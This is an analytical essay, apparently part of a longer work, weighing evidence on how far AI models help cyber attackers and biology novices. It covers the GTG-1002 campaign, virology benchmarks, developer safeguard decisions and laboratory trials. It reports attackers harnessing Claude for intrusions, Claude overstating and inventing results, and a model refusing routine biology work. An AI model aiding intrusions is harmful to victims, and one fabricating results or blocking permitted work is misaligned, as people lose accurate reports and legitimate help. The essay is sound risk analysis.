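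Claude's mistakes limited the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results. Some passwords it reported did not work, and some apparently secret discoveries were public information. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Why some security experts were unconvinced

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported both alarm and scepticism about the campaign. According to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as suspicious internet addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Heise also reported that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt". A consultant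 quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

This is a strong objection, because without technical traces outsiders can't easily check who the attackers were, how many break-ins succeeded or how much of the work Claude did. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic says it based the figure on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but a share of requests is different from a share of the hours a human team would have needed. A model can send hundreds of requests to do something a person would do with one well-chosen command.

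Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models complied so much more readily with attackers than with everyone else. The reason may be that a well-funded group had spent time building a system around the model, while most users just type requests. Anthropic's account of the errors also suggests that the campaign took more effort than the headline figure implies. Neither this possible explanation nor Anthropic's account replaces evidence that outsiders can examine.

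Critics also pointed out that the attackers used familiar methods. Anthropic agreed that the attackers had relied "overwhelmingly" on publicly available security tools and that the attackers' own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. Marginal risk counts only what a model adds to what attackers could already do, and they could already use these tools, so Anthropic can't attribute the whole campaign to Claude. To isolate Claude's contribution, researchers would need to compare the campaign with one in which a similar group used the same tools and ordinary automation, and nobody has published that comparison.

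Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator worried about the campaign that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Anthropic also recommended that organisations use AI for defence, a service it sells. But Meta also had a commercial interest, because it competed with Anthropic and released open-weight models that strict rules might have restricted. Anthropic had also made the unflattering admission that its own product had helped people break into companies and government agencies. None of this shows whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

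### Speed and scale as uplift

A model that does the work faster can increase the harm even if every method was old. The speed can let an attacker reach more targets, which raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. Most trials don't measure this because they give each participant one task and assess how well it goes.

Suppose a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to attack one organisation, and a model takes over a share *s* of that work. In the same time, the attacker can now attack more organisations by a factor of:

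1 / (1 − s)

If the model does 80 per cent of the work, the attacker can attack five times as many targets in the same time. If it does 90 per cent, the attacker can attack ten times as many. Checking for false results reduces the gain. If an attack takes 40 hours without the model, and the model does 90 per cent of that work but the attacker spends four hours checking its results, each target takes the attacker eight hours and the gain falls back to five times. If the model's attacks also succeed only half as often as the attacker's own, the number of successful attacks is two and a half times what it was without the model.

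The calculation assumes that the attacker's time is the main limit and that there are plenty of equally vulnerable targets. It also treats Anthropic's figure as a share of working hours, which it may not be. But it shows why "nothing new" is a poor answer to the claim of uplift. Even if the methods are old, attackers may extort more victims when each attack takes less work.

This kind of uplift mainly benefits people who can already attack. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic also predicted that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar campaigns, but this campaign is not evidence that they can. The evidence on cyber offence in 2025 was mostly about existing attackers getting more done, whereas the worry about biology is mostly about novices gaining new skills.

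AI can speed up defenders' work too. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its own investigation. Defenders will benefit unevenly, since a large bank can buy such help more easily than a village clinic. The NCSC saw only "a remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The organisations least able to defend themselves could become easier targets even if well-funded ones became safer.

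### How cyber harm differs from biological harm

Cyber crime is common, and its victims can measure much of what they lose. Most of the damage can also be repaired, unlike deaths in a pandemic. An organisation can restore its files from backups, change its passwords and perhaps claim on its insurance. A software company can send the same fix to every customer, although many will install it late.

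One exception is the August case, in which the criminal stole health records, which can't be made secret again once they are public. Still, this kind of harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of victims. Some malicious programs copy themselves between computers and can spread much faster, but engineers can disconnect or rebuild the infected machines.

Amodei's argument from severity therefore gives little support for ranking ordinary cyber crime above bias. A policymaker could still rank it higher because it is so common or so costly, but would then have to compare two harms that are both already happening. The comparison would have to take into account that victims of extortion usually know what happened to them, while victims of biased hiring software seldom do.

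The case for treating cyber offence as a possible catastrophe depends on attacks that interrupt hospitals, electricity or water. An hour without power may do little lasting damage, but an outage of several weeks could kill many people. The NCSC has called ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to British organisations, citing an attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, that had "a significant impact on citizens". It also joined a 2024 warning that the group Volt Typhoon had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. These cases show that attackers can reach essential services, but not how much a language model would help them.

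The two campaigns of 2025 are also limited evidence of this danger. The extortion victims included health-care organisations and emergency services, but the harm Anthropic described was stolen data and threats to release it. GTG-1002 sought information. Anthropic did not report that anyone lost medical treatment, power or water in either campaign.

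## Late 2024 to mid-2025: models pass experts on biology tests and developers add safeguards

In 2025 developers still had to judge a new model's biological risk from tests, although investigators could already examine real cyber attacks. In April a leading model outscored most virologists on questions about failed experiments. Anthropic then released a model under stricter safeguards against biological misuse in May, and OpenAI did the same in July, although neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

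### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments with viruses often fail for reasons that textbooks don't explain. A researcher will typically show a more experienced colleague a picture of the cells and ask what went wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model could take that colleague's place.

For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also excluded some material it considered too hazardous.

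SecureBio gave virologists questions on the methods they said they knew best, and they still averaged only 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test, and it beat 94 per cent of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that person had answered.

| | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in their own specialties | 22.1% (average) | – |
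| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

The experts' low average partly reflects strict marking. Each question comes with several statements, and a participant has to select every correct one and no incorrect ones. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each correctly 75 per cent of the time will get the whole question right about 24 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent per statement, that rises to 44 per cent. These results are close to the real scores of the experts and o3, so a fairly modest difference in judgement could explain why o3 scored twice as high.

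The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts often disagreed with it. SecureBio suggests that models did well because their training data contain the combined knowledge of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which the models consistently gave a different answer from the key, so the key may be wrong on those questions.

Later models have mostly scored higher. TakeoverBench's results page, *Biological weapons development*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 40 per cent in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 per cent that November. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who took the test, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did so too.

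Other biology tests followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Lenni Justen compared models with experts on benchmarks covering textbook knowledge, published research and laboratory methods. Ho and Berg (2025) combined his data with other results in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Models had mostly scored below experts in early 2023, but two years later the best models clearly exceeded experts on most of the tests and were approaching perfect scores.

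Models did less well when they had to write their own answers, so their lead over experts depended partly on the multiple-choice format. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures into open questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42 per cent, and none of the models OpenAI tested matched that.

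### Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has set capability thresholds for its models, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific background, such as an undergraduate degree, obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches this threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

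Anthropic faced this situation with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had run a planning trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other participants also had Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

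Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the internet-only average to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk.

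By that rule Opus 4 passed, but Anthropic considered its uplift of 2.53 times too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out the danger. That was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points in the scores of both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If that is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 times, so the true figure could easily have been above the limit.

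The uplift ratio of 2.53 compares average marks, so it doesn't show that Opus 4 made an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The model helped people get more of the plan right, but an attack fails if one essential step fails. Every participant made critical errors, so apparently nobody wrote a plan that would have worked, with or without the model.

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 worked alone on two long virology tasks. It scored 0.83 on one, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of reaching the threshold, and 0.72 on the other. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but that its mistakes would still stop many attackers.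 The Virology Capabilities Test was little help in deciding whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards and kept Sonnet 4 under the existing ones. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection, and might remove it if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

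Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new measures. Separate language models check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop people from getting help throughout a long project, so it did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also tightened security, because a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without these checks.

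Such safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. In a 2026 comparison of models, SecureBio noted that Opus 4 had refused more than 90 per cent of a test about dangerous human pathogens and over half of a test on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted, which may help established laboratories more than a student working alone.

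### OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can research a subject, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

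OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so several later improvements could together take a model over it, even if each looked minor. This reasoning avoids overlooking gradual change, but it does not establish whether this particular model had crossed the threshold.

Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and good judgement. Some of its mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with partial experience. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who persisted despite such setbacks. These were the experts' opinions about novices, and OpenAI reported no controlled trial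 of novices using the agent.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included training it to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI took the same precaution with its GPT-5 reasoning model, again without definitive evidence.

OpenAI also tested the agent for bias. In one test, users gave a typically male or female name and then made a request, such as for a fairy tale. The agent produced slightly fewer harmful stereotypes than earlier models. OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would refuse to make important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or credit, based on highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten checks.

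Ten checks are far too few to find a small but widespread bias. A tester who tried ten pairs of applicants from the hiring audit would have had about a two in three chance of never seeing GPT-3.5-turbo accept the White-named applicant and reject the other. A refusal also doesn't show that the agent would treat people fairly if it did make the decision. OpenAI set a threshold at which worrying biology results would require new safeguards, but no comparable threshold for bias. In this respect, its release process followed the order Amodei had proposed to the Senate.

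### From a test score to an attack

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that a model has knowledge few people have. To benefit from that knowledge, a novice would have to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry out the lab work.

The test makes the first of these look easier than it is. For each question, a virologist has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant image and described the experiment clearly. A novice might leave out the detail that matters, or not realise that anything had gone wrong. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can teach someone enough to reach the point where they get stuck. The test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to get stuck on.

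Novices also have difficulty recognising a good answer. Even GPT-5.5 got nearly half the questions wrong under the strict marking, and a wrong answer may sound as confident as a right one. But a novice who follows bad advice and sees the experiment fail can try another suggestion if they have enough time, money and material.

The test has no practical part, so it does not measure whether a person could do the laboratory work. The results suggest that this work does not require answering such questions unaided, because the virologists who averaged 22.1 per cent do it successfully. They can ask colleagues, repeat an experiment and learn from the result. A model might advise a novice much as colleagues would, but the novice would still lack the virologists' years of practice.

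AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* nonetheless warned that AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". That claim goes further than the test supports, because no amateur used a model in it. When SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether they used language models in their work, all said no, although almost all thought a model that could match their own performance on such questions would make them much more productive. Researchers later tested novices with models, on written questions and in the laboratory.

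### Whether developers were measuring the right thing

In their June 2025 critique for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined how eight developers assessed biological risk. To their knowledge, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no results. Among the others, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

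They thought the benchmarks varied greatly in quality. One common test is a science-style quiz on dangerous knowledge. In another, the model has to find errors added to published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, but were still reluctant to infer uplift from multiple-choice questions. They argued that a low score on these benchmarks is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous.

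Other evaluations were hard to judge because developers published so little about them. In Anthropic's planning trial, the control group scored 25 per cent, so the fivefold uplift that Anthropic said would mean significant additional risk required a score of 125 per cent. Ho and Berg noted that Anthropic had not stated the maximum score. If it was 100 per cent, no model could have reached that level. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan might help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would not help one. Ho and Berg also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little, because finding a danger creates extra work and delay.

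Their third criticism was that the evaluations left out physical obstacles. Written tests can't measure skill with laboratory equipment, and they provide little evidence of whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics might be exaggerating the importance of manual skill, since experts on synthetic viruses don't usually treat it as the main barrier. They also acknowledged that many people already have access to laboratories.

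One review of the evaluations concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in adding safeguards. Both can be true because Anthropic's policy calls for safeguards when the company can't rule the danger out, and weak tests can't rule it out. But a developer could justify almost any precaution by pointing to poor tests, so the argument becomes less convincing if nobody tries to improve them.

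### The case that models already raised the risk

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also thought the tests were inadequate, but drew a more alarming conclusion. They argued that developers relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this created a false sense of security. They released a first version in June 2025, and RAND published the paper that December.

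The researchers studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down every step in producing a contagious virus. From these cases they identified what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and argued that language models can put those things into words. If they are right, much of what sceptics call tacit knowledge could be explained to a novice but hasn't been yet.

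Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. All three models were older and less capable than Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

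The Norwegian case is a good reason not to assume that an amateur will give up at the first practical difficulty. But it involved chemistry, which doesn't require keeping biological material alive, and one success doesn't show how many similar attempts failed. The amateur also succeeded without a language model, so the case is better evidence of what a determined person can already do than of how much a model adds.

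The conversations have a similar limitation. They show that models could give accurate instructions, but no novice followed those instructions in a laboratory, and there was no comparison group using only the internet. Brent and McKelvey may be right that models had raised the risk, but their evidence doesn't show by how much. Peppin and colleagues, who had concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, had no laboratory results either.

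### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The two sides make different predictions about how novices would perform in physical laboratory work. A randomised trial could compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have a model without safeguards, using harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones.

| Internet only | Internet and model | Most likely explanation |
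|---|---|---|
| Most fail | Most succeed | The model supplies much of what novices lack, as Brent and McKelvey argue |
| Most fail | Most fail | Practical skill is still a barrier, or the novices had too little time |
| Most succeed | Most succeed | The task is within novices' reach without a model |

People discussed the last possibility in response to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a blog post about how to design such tests. One person replied that this result would be bad news, but that safeguards on models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk, because people could succeed without the models.

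Novices may complete the whole chain of work too rarely for a trial to measure a model's effect. If 5 per cent succeeded with the internet and 10 per cent with a model, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Individual steps are easier to measure. If a model raised success at one step from 40 to 60 per cent, about 100 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could also use records of the conversations to see whether novices failed to ask a useful question, rejected good advice, or understood the advice but could not follow it.

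Ho and Berg warn that even a large laboratory trial might overestimate uplift if the tasks were too simple or the organisers provided equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It might also underestimate uplift if it ended too soon, or because volunteers are less determined than somebody planning an attack. Researchers would need separate evidence about suppliers and access to laboratories to find out whether an attacker could get the equipment.

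Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills, and SecureBio was planning its own laboratory studies. Ho and Berg thought such trials might be too expensive to repeat for every new model and suggested running them at regular intervals, such as every six months.

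## June 2025 to November 2026: novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial that could test these predictions. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves a series of biology tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported no significant difference in how many people in each group completed the main sequence of tasks. But so few people completed it that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

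### How the trial worked

The study accepted only volunteers with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a population average of 100. They were probably better prepared for laboratory work than most members of the public.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using the models. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. They were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

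The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in producing a virus. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of genetic material. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

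The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked the other group from using every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. Four of the 76 people in that group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI tools, but excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

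The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had also registered one main outcome in advance, whether a participant completed all three core tasks. This avoided a dispute like the one over OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

### What the participants achieved

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
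| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

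Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal.

The models may have helped people grow cells. The p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold, but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

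The result for growing cells looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In that group, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because the groups are no longer the ones randomly assigned, and people who stayed to the end may differ from those who left.

Participants who succeeded at one core task were more likely to succeed at the others. Of the 76 people who had only the internet, five (about 7%) completed all three tasks, compared with the roughly 1% expected if success at each had been independent. This is partly because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, but some people were probably also better at laboratory work in general. Multiplying average success rates can therefore underestimate what the most capable novices can do.

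Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which uses data and starting assumptions to calculate how probable each size of effect is. They estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

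They also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three, so a few extra people who get started can raise the figures for every later step. A further analysis accounted for this by comparing how far each person got, and estimated the probability that models helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

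Getting further could matter outside the trial, where an attacker could keep working after eight weeks. A person who has nearly finished by then might succeed in twelve. But the trial did not test whether the model group would have completed more tasks with extra time.

### The chance of missing a doubling

If the models had doubled the success rate on the core sequence, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. On average, a doubling would produce about five successes in the internet group and ten in the model group. But with five successes in the internet group, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people in the model group had succeeded. The test the researchers originally planned would have raised the chance of detection to about 39 per cent, but it is unreliable when so few people succeed.

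Hong and colleagues published similar figures. They put the trial's power at 36 per cent if models doubled the odds of success (a success rate of about 12 per cent) and 73 per cent if models tripled them (about 17 per cent).

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. Their pilot work suggested success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, they would have needed more than 250 people in each group.

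The results still make large effects unlikely. At the upper end of the 95 per cent interval, models made success about 2.6 times as likely, or added about seven successes per hundred people. The interval for the model group's success rate runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, which is very hard to reconcile with the 40 per cent in the researchers' plans. But the models might have doubled the chance of success, halved it or made no difference.

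Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, had earlier estimated epidemic risk by assuming that future systems would enable a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work. The models of mid-2025 probably enabled a smaller share than that within 156 hours, even though the trial's tasks were easier than the real work and the organisers supplied the materials. This result is consistent with his estimate, which was about later systems and people with no time limit.

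### A result that surprised the experts

Most specialists had expected the models to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results came out, each forecast how many participants would complete the core sequence.

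| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast uplift. The forecast rate of 27 per cent with models is far above the range consistent with the data. But it is about two and a quarter times the forecast rate of 12 per cent without models, and an uplift of that size is just inside the trial's 95 per cent interval.

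Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would be 0.7 per cent if a later trial found success rates of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, compared with 0.3 per cent if later models still gave no large uplift. They thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk. This makes sense if skill is only one of several obstacles.

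### How people used the models

The participants with models sent them 23 prompts a day on average, but both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single language model. Participants could divide their time among models from three companies, so this doesn't show that video was more useful than all the models together. But video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in writing.

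People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from one. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see the models as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

Hong and colleagues think the trial may have exposed the gap between answering an expert's written questions and helping a novice. They also suggest that the participants may not have been skilled at using the models, in which case people with more practice might have gained more.

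The models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer study of that task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

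Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose materials from a collection and decide on a method. They could do this at a desk, so a language model should have been especially useful. According to the original trial data, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That leaves 44 people who had the right materials and still failed, which suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle.

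The notebooks suggest a different explanation. Many people whose requests had counted as correct had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials, another four used the wrong method, and the remaining 29 took an approach that could have worked.

| Model group, DNA task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
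| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials (original) or a workable approach (reanalysis) | 56 | 29 |
| Failed because of the choice of materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Failed despite a sound choice | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a sound choice | 21% | 41% |

On the new count, about two-thirds of the people who requested materials and failed had an approach that could not have worked, however skilful they were. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice at this stage. A later model that makes fewer mistakes could help a great deal if people fail because the model gives them the wrong plan, but it may not help much if most fail because they lack manual skill.

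If the 31 people with an unworkable approach had received correct advice and then succeeded as often as the other 29 (41 per cent), about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the DNA task. That is 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. With only 29 people, the 41 per cent could also easily be ten points too high. Rodriguez and colleagues write that success "could be as high as" that figure.

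Practical difficulties also remained. More than half of the people with a workable approach gave up or had not completed the task when the trial ended. Another 17 people in the model group never requested any materials.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. But their study had no new participants, and no novice used a 2026 model in a laboratory. The comparison between the groups is unchanged, with 12 people completing the DNA task with models and 14 without. They looked closely at one step, chosen partly because they expected models to be good at it, so models may have given better or worse advice on other steps.

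### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

The reanalysis came out during a wider argument about tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, had argued in October that people who rely on it as a barrier are lumping together skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they arrange these skills by how long they take to learn:

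| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure without missing steps | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the hardest of these skills are real barriers for a novice, but argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only the basic ones, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. Those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is limited evidence of what someone could do alone.

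The trial is better evidence on that point because nobody taught the participants the tasks. Without a model or a teacher, 55 per cent learned to grow cells, which people often assume takes a mentor. This supports the claim that beginners can pick up individual techniques within weeks. But only 6.6 per cent of the same group completed the core sequence, so a novice who can learn each technique may still not learn them all in time.

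The forecasts also give reason for caution about specialists' judgement. The virologists expected 30 per cent of novices to complete the sequence with the internet alone, more than four times the true figure. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and their answers varied, but people who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their estimates could have the same fault.

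*From Protocol to Pipette*, a University of Virginia commentary from March 2026, interprets the trial in the opposite way. It argues that manual skill, familiarity with equipment and other tacit knowledge remain significant barriers, and that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It was published eight months before the reanalysis suggested that many failures in the DNA task began with the desk work. The commentary also describes a way around the physical barrier that neither group in the trial could use, which is to design an experiment with AI and pay trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. A novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and preventing misuse would depend more on the laboratory's checks on its customers.

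*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The pilot was also based on the view that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person without the model and three with it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three without the model and four with it.

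The pilot had too few people to produce a convincing result. Even if all five people with the model had finished, a gap that large would have arisen by chance more than one time in five. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have raised the success rate in both groups.

The pilot was more useful for showing how a model can get in a novice's way. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text-only version in the final study seemed to avoid this problem, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The Los Alamos researchers concluded that future studies should focus on recording such details instead of testing for statistical significance. Developers can use those details to see where people need help and where safeguards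 might work, but the details can't measure how much a model raises the chance of success, which a government would need to know to compare this risk with others.

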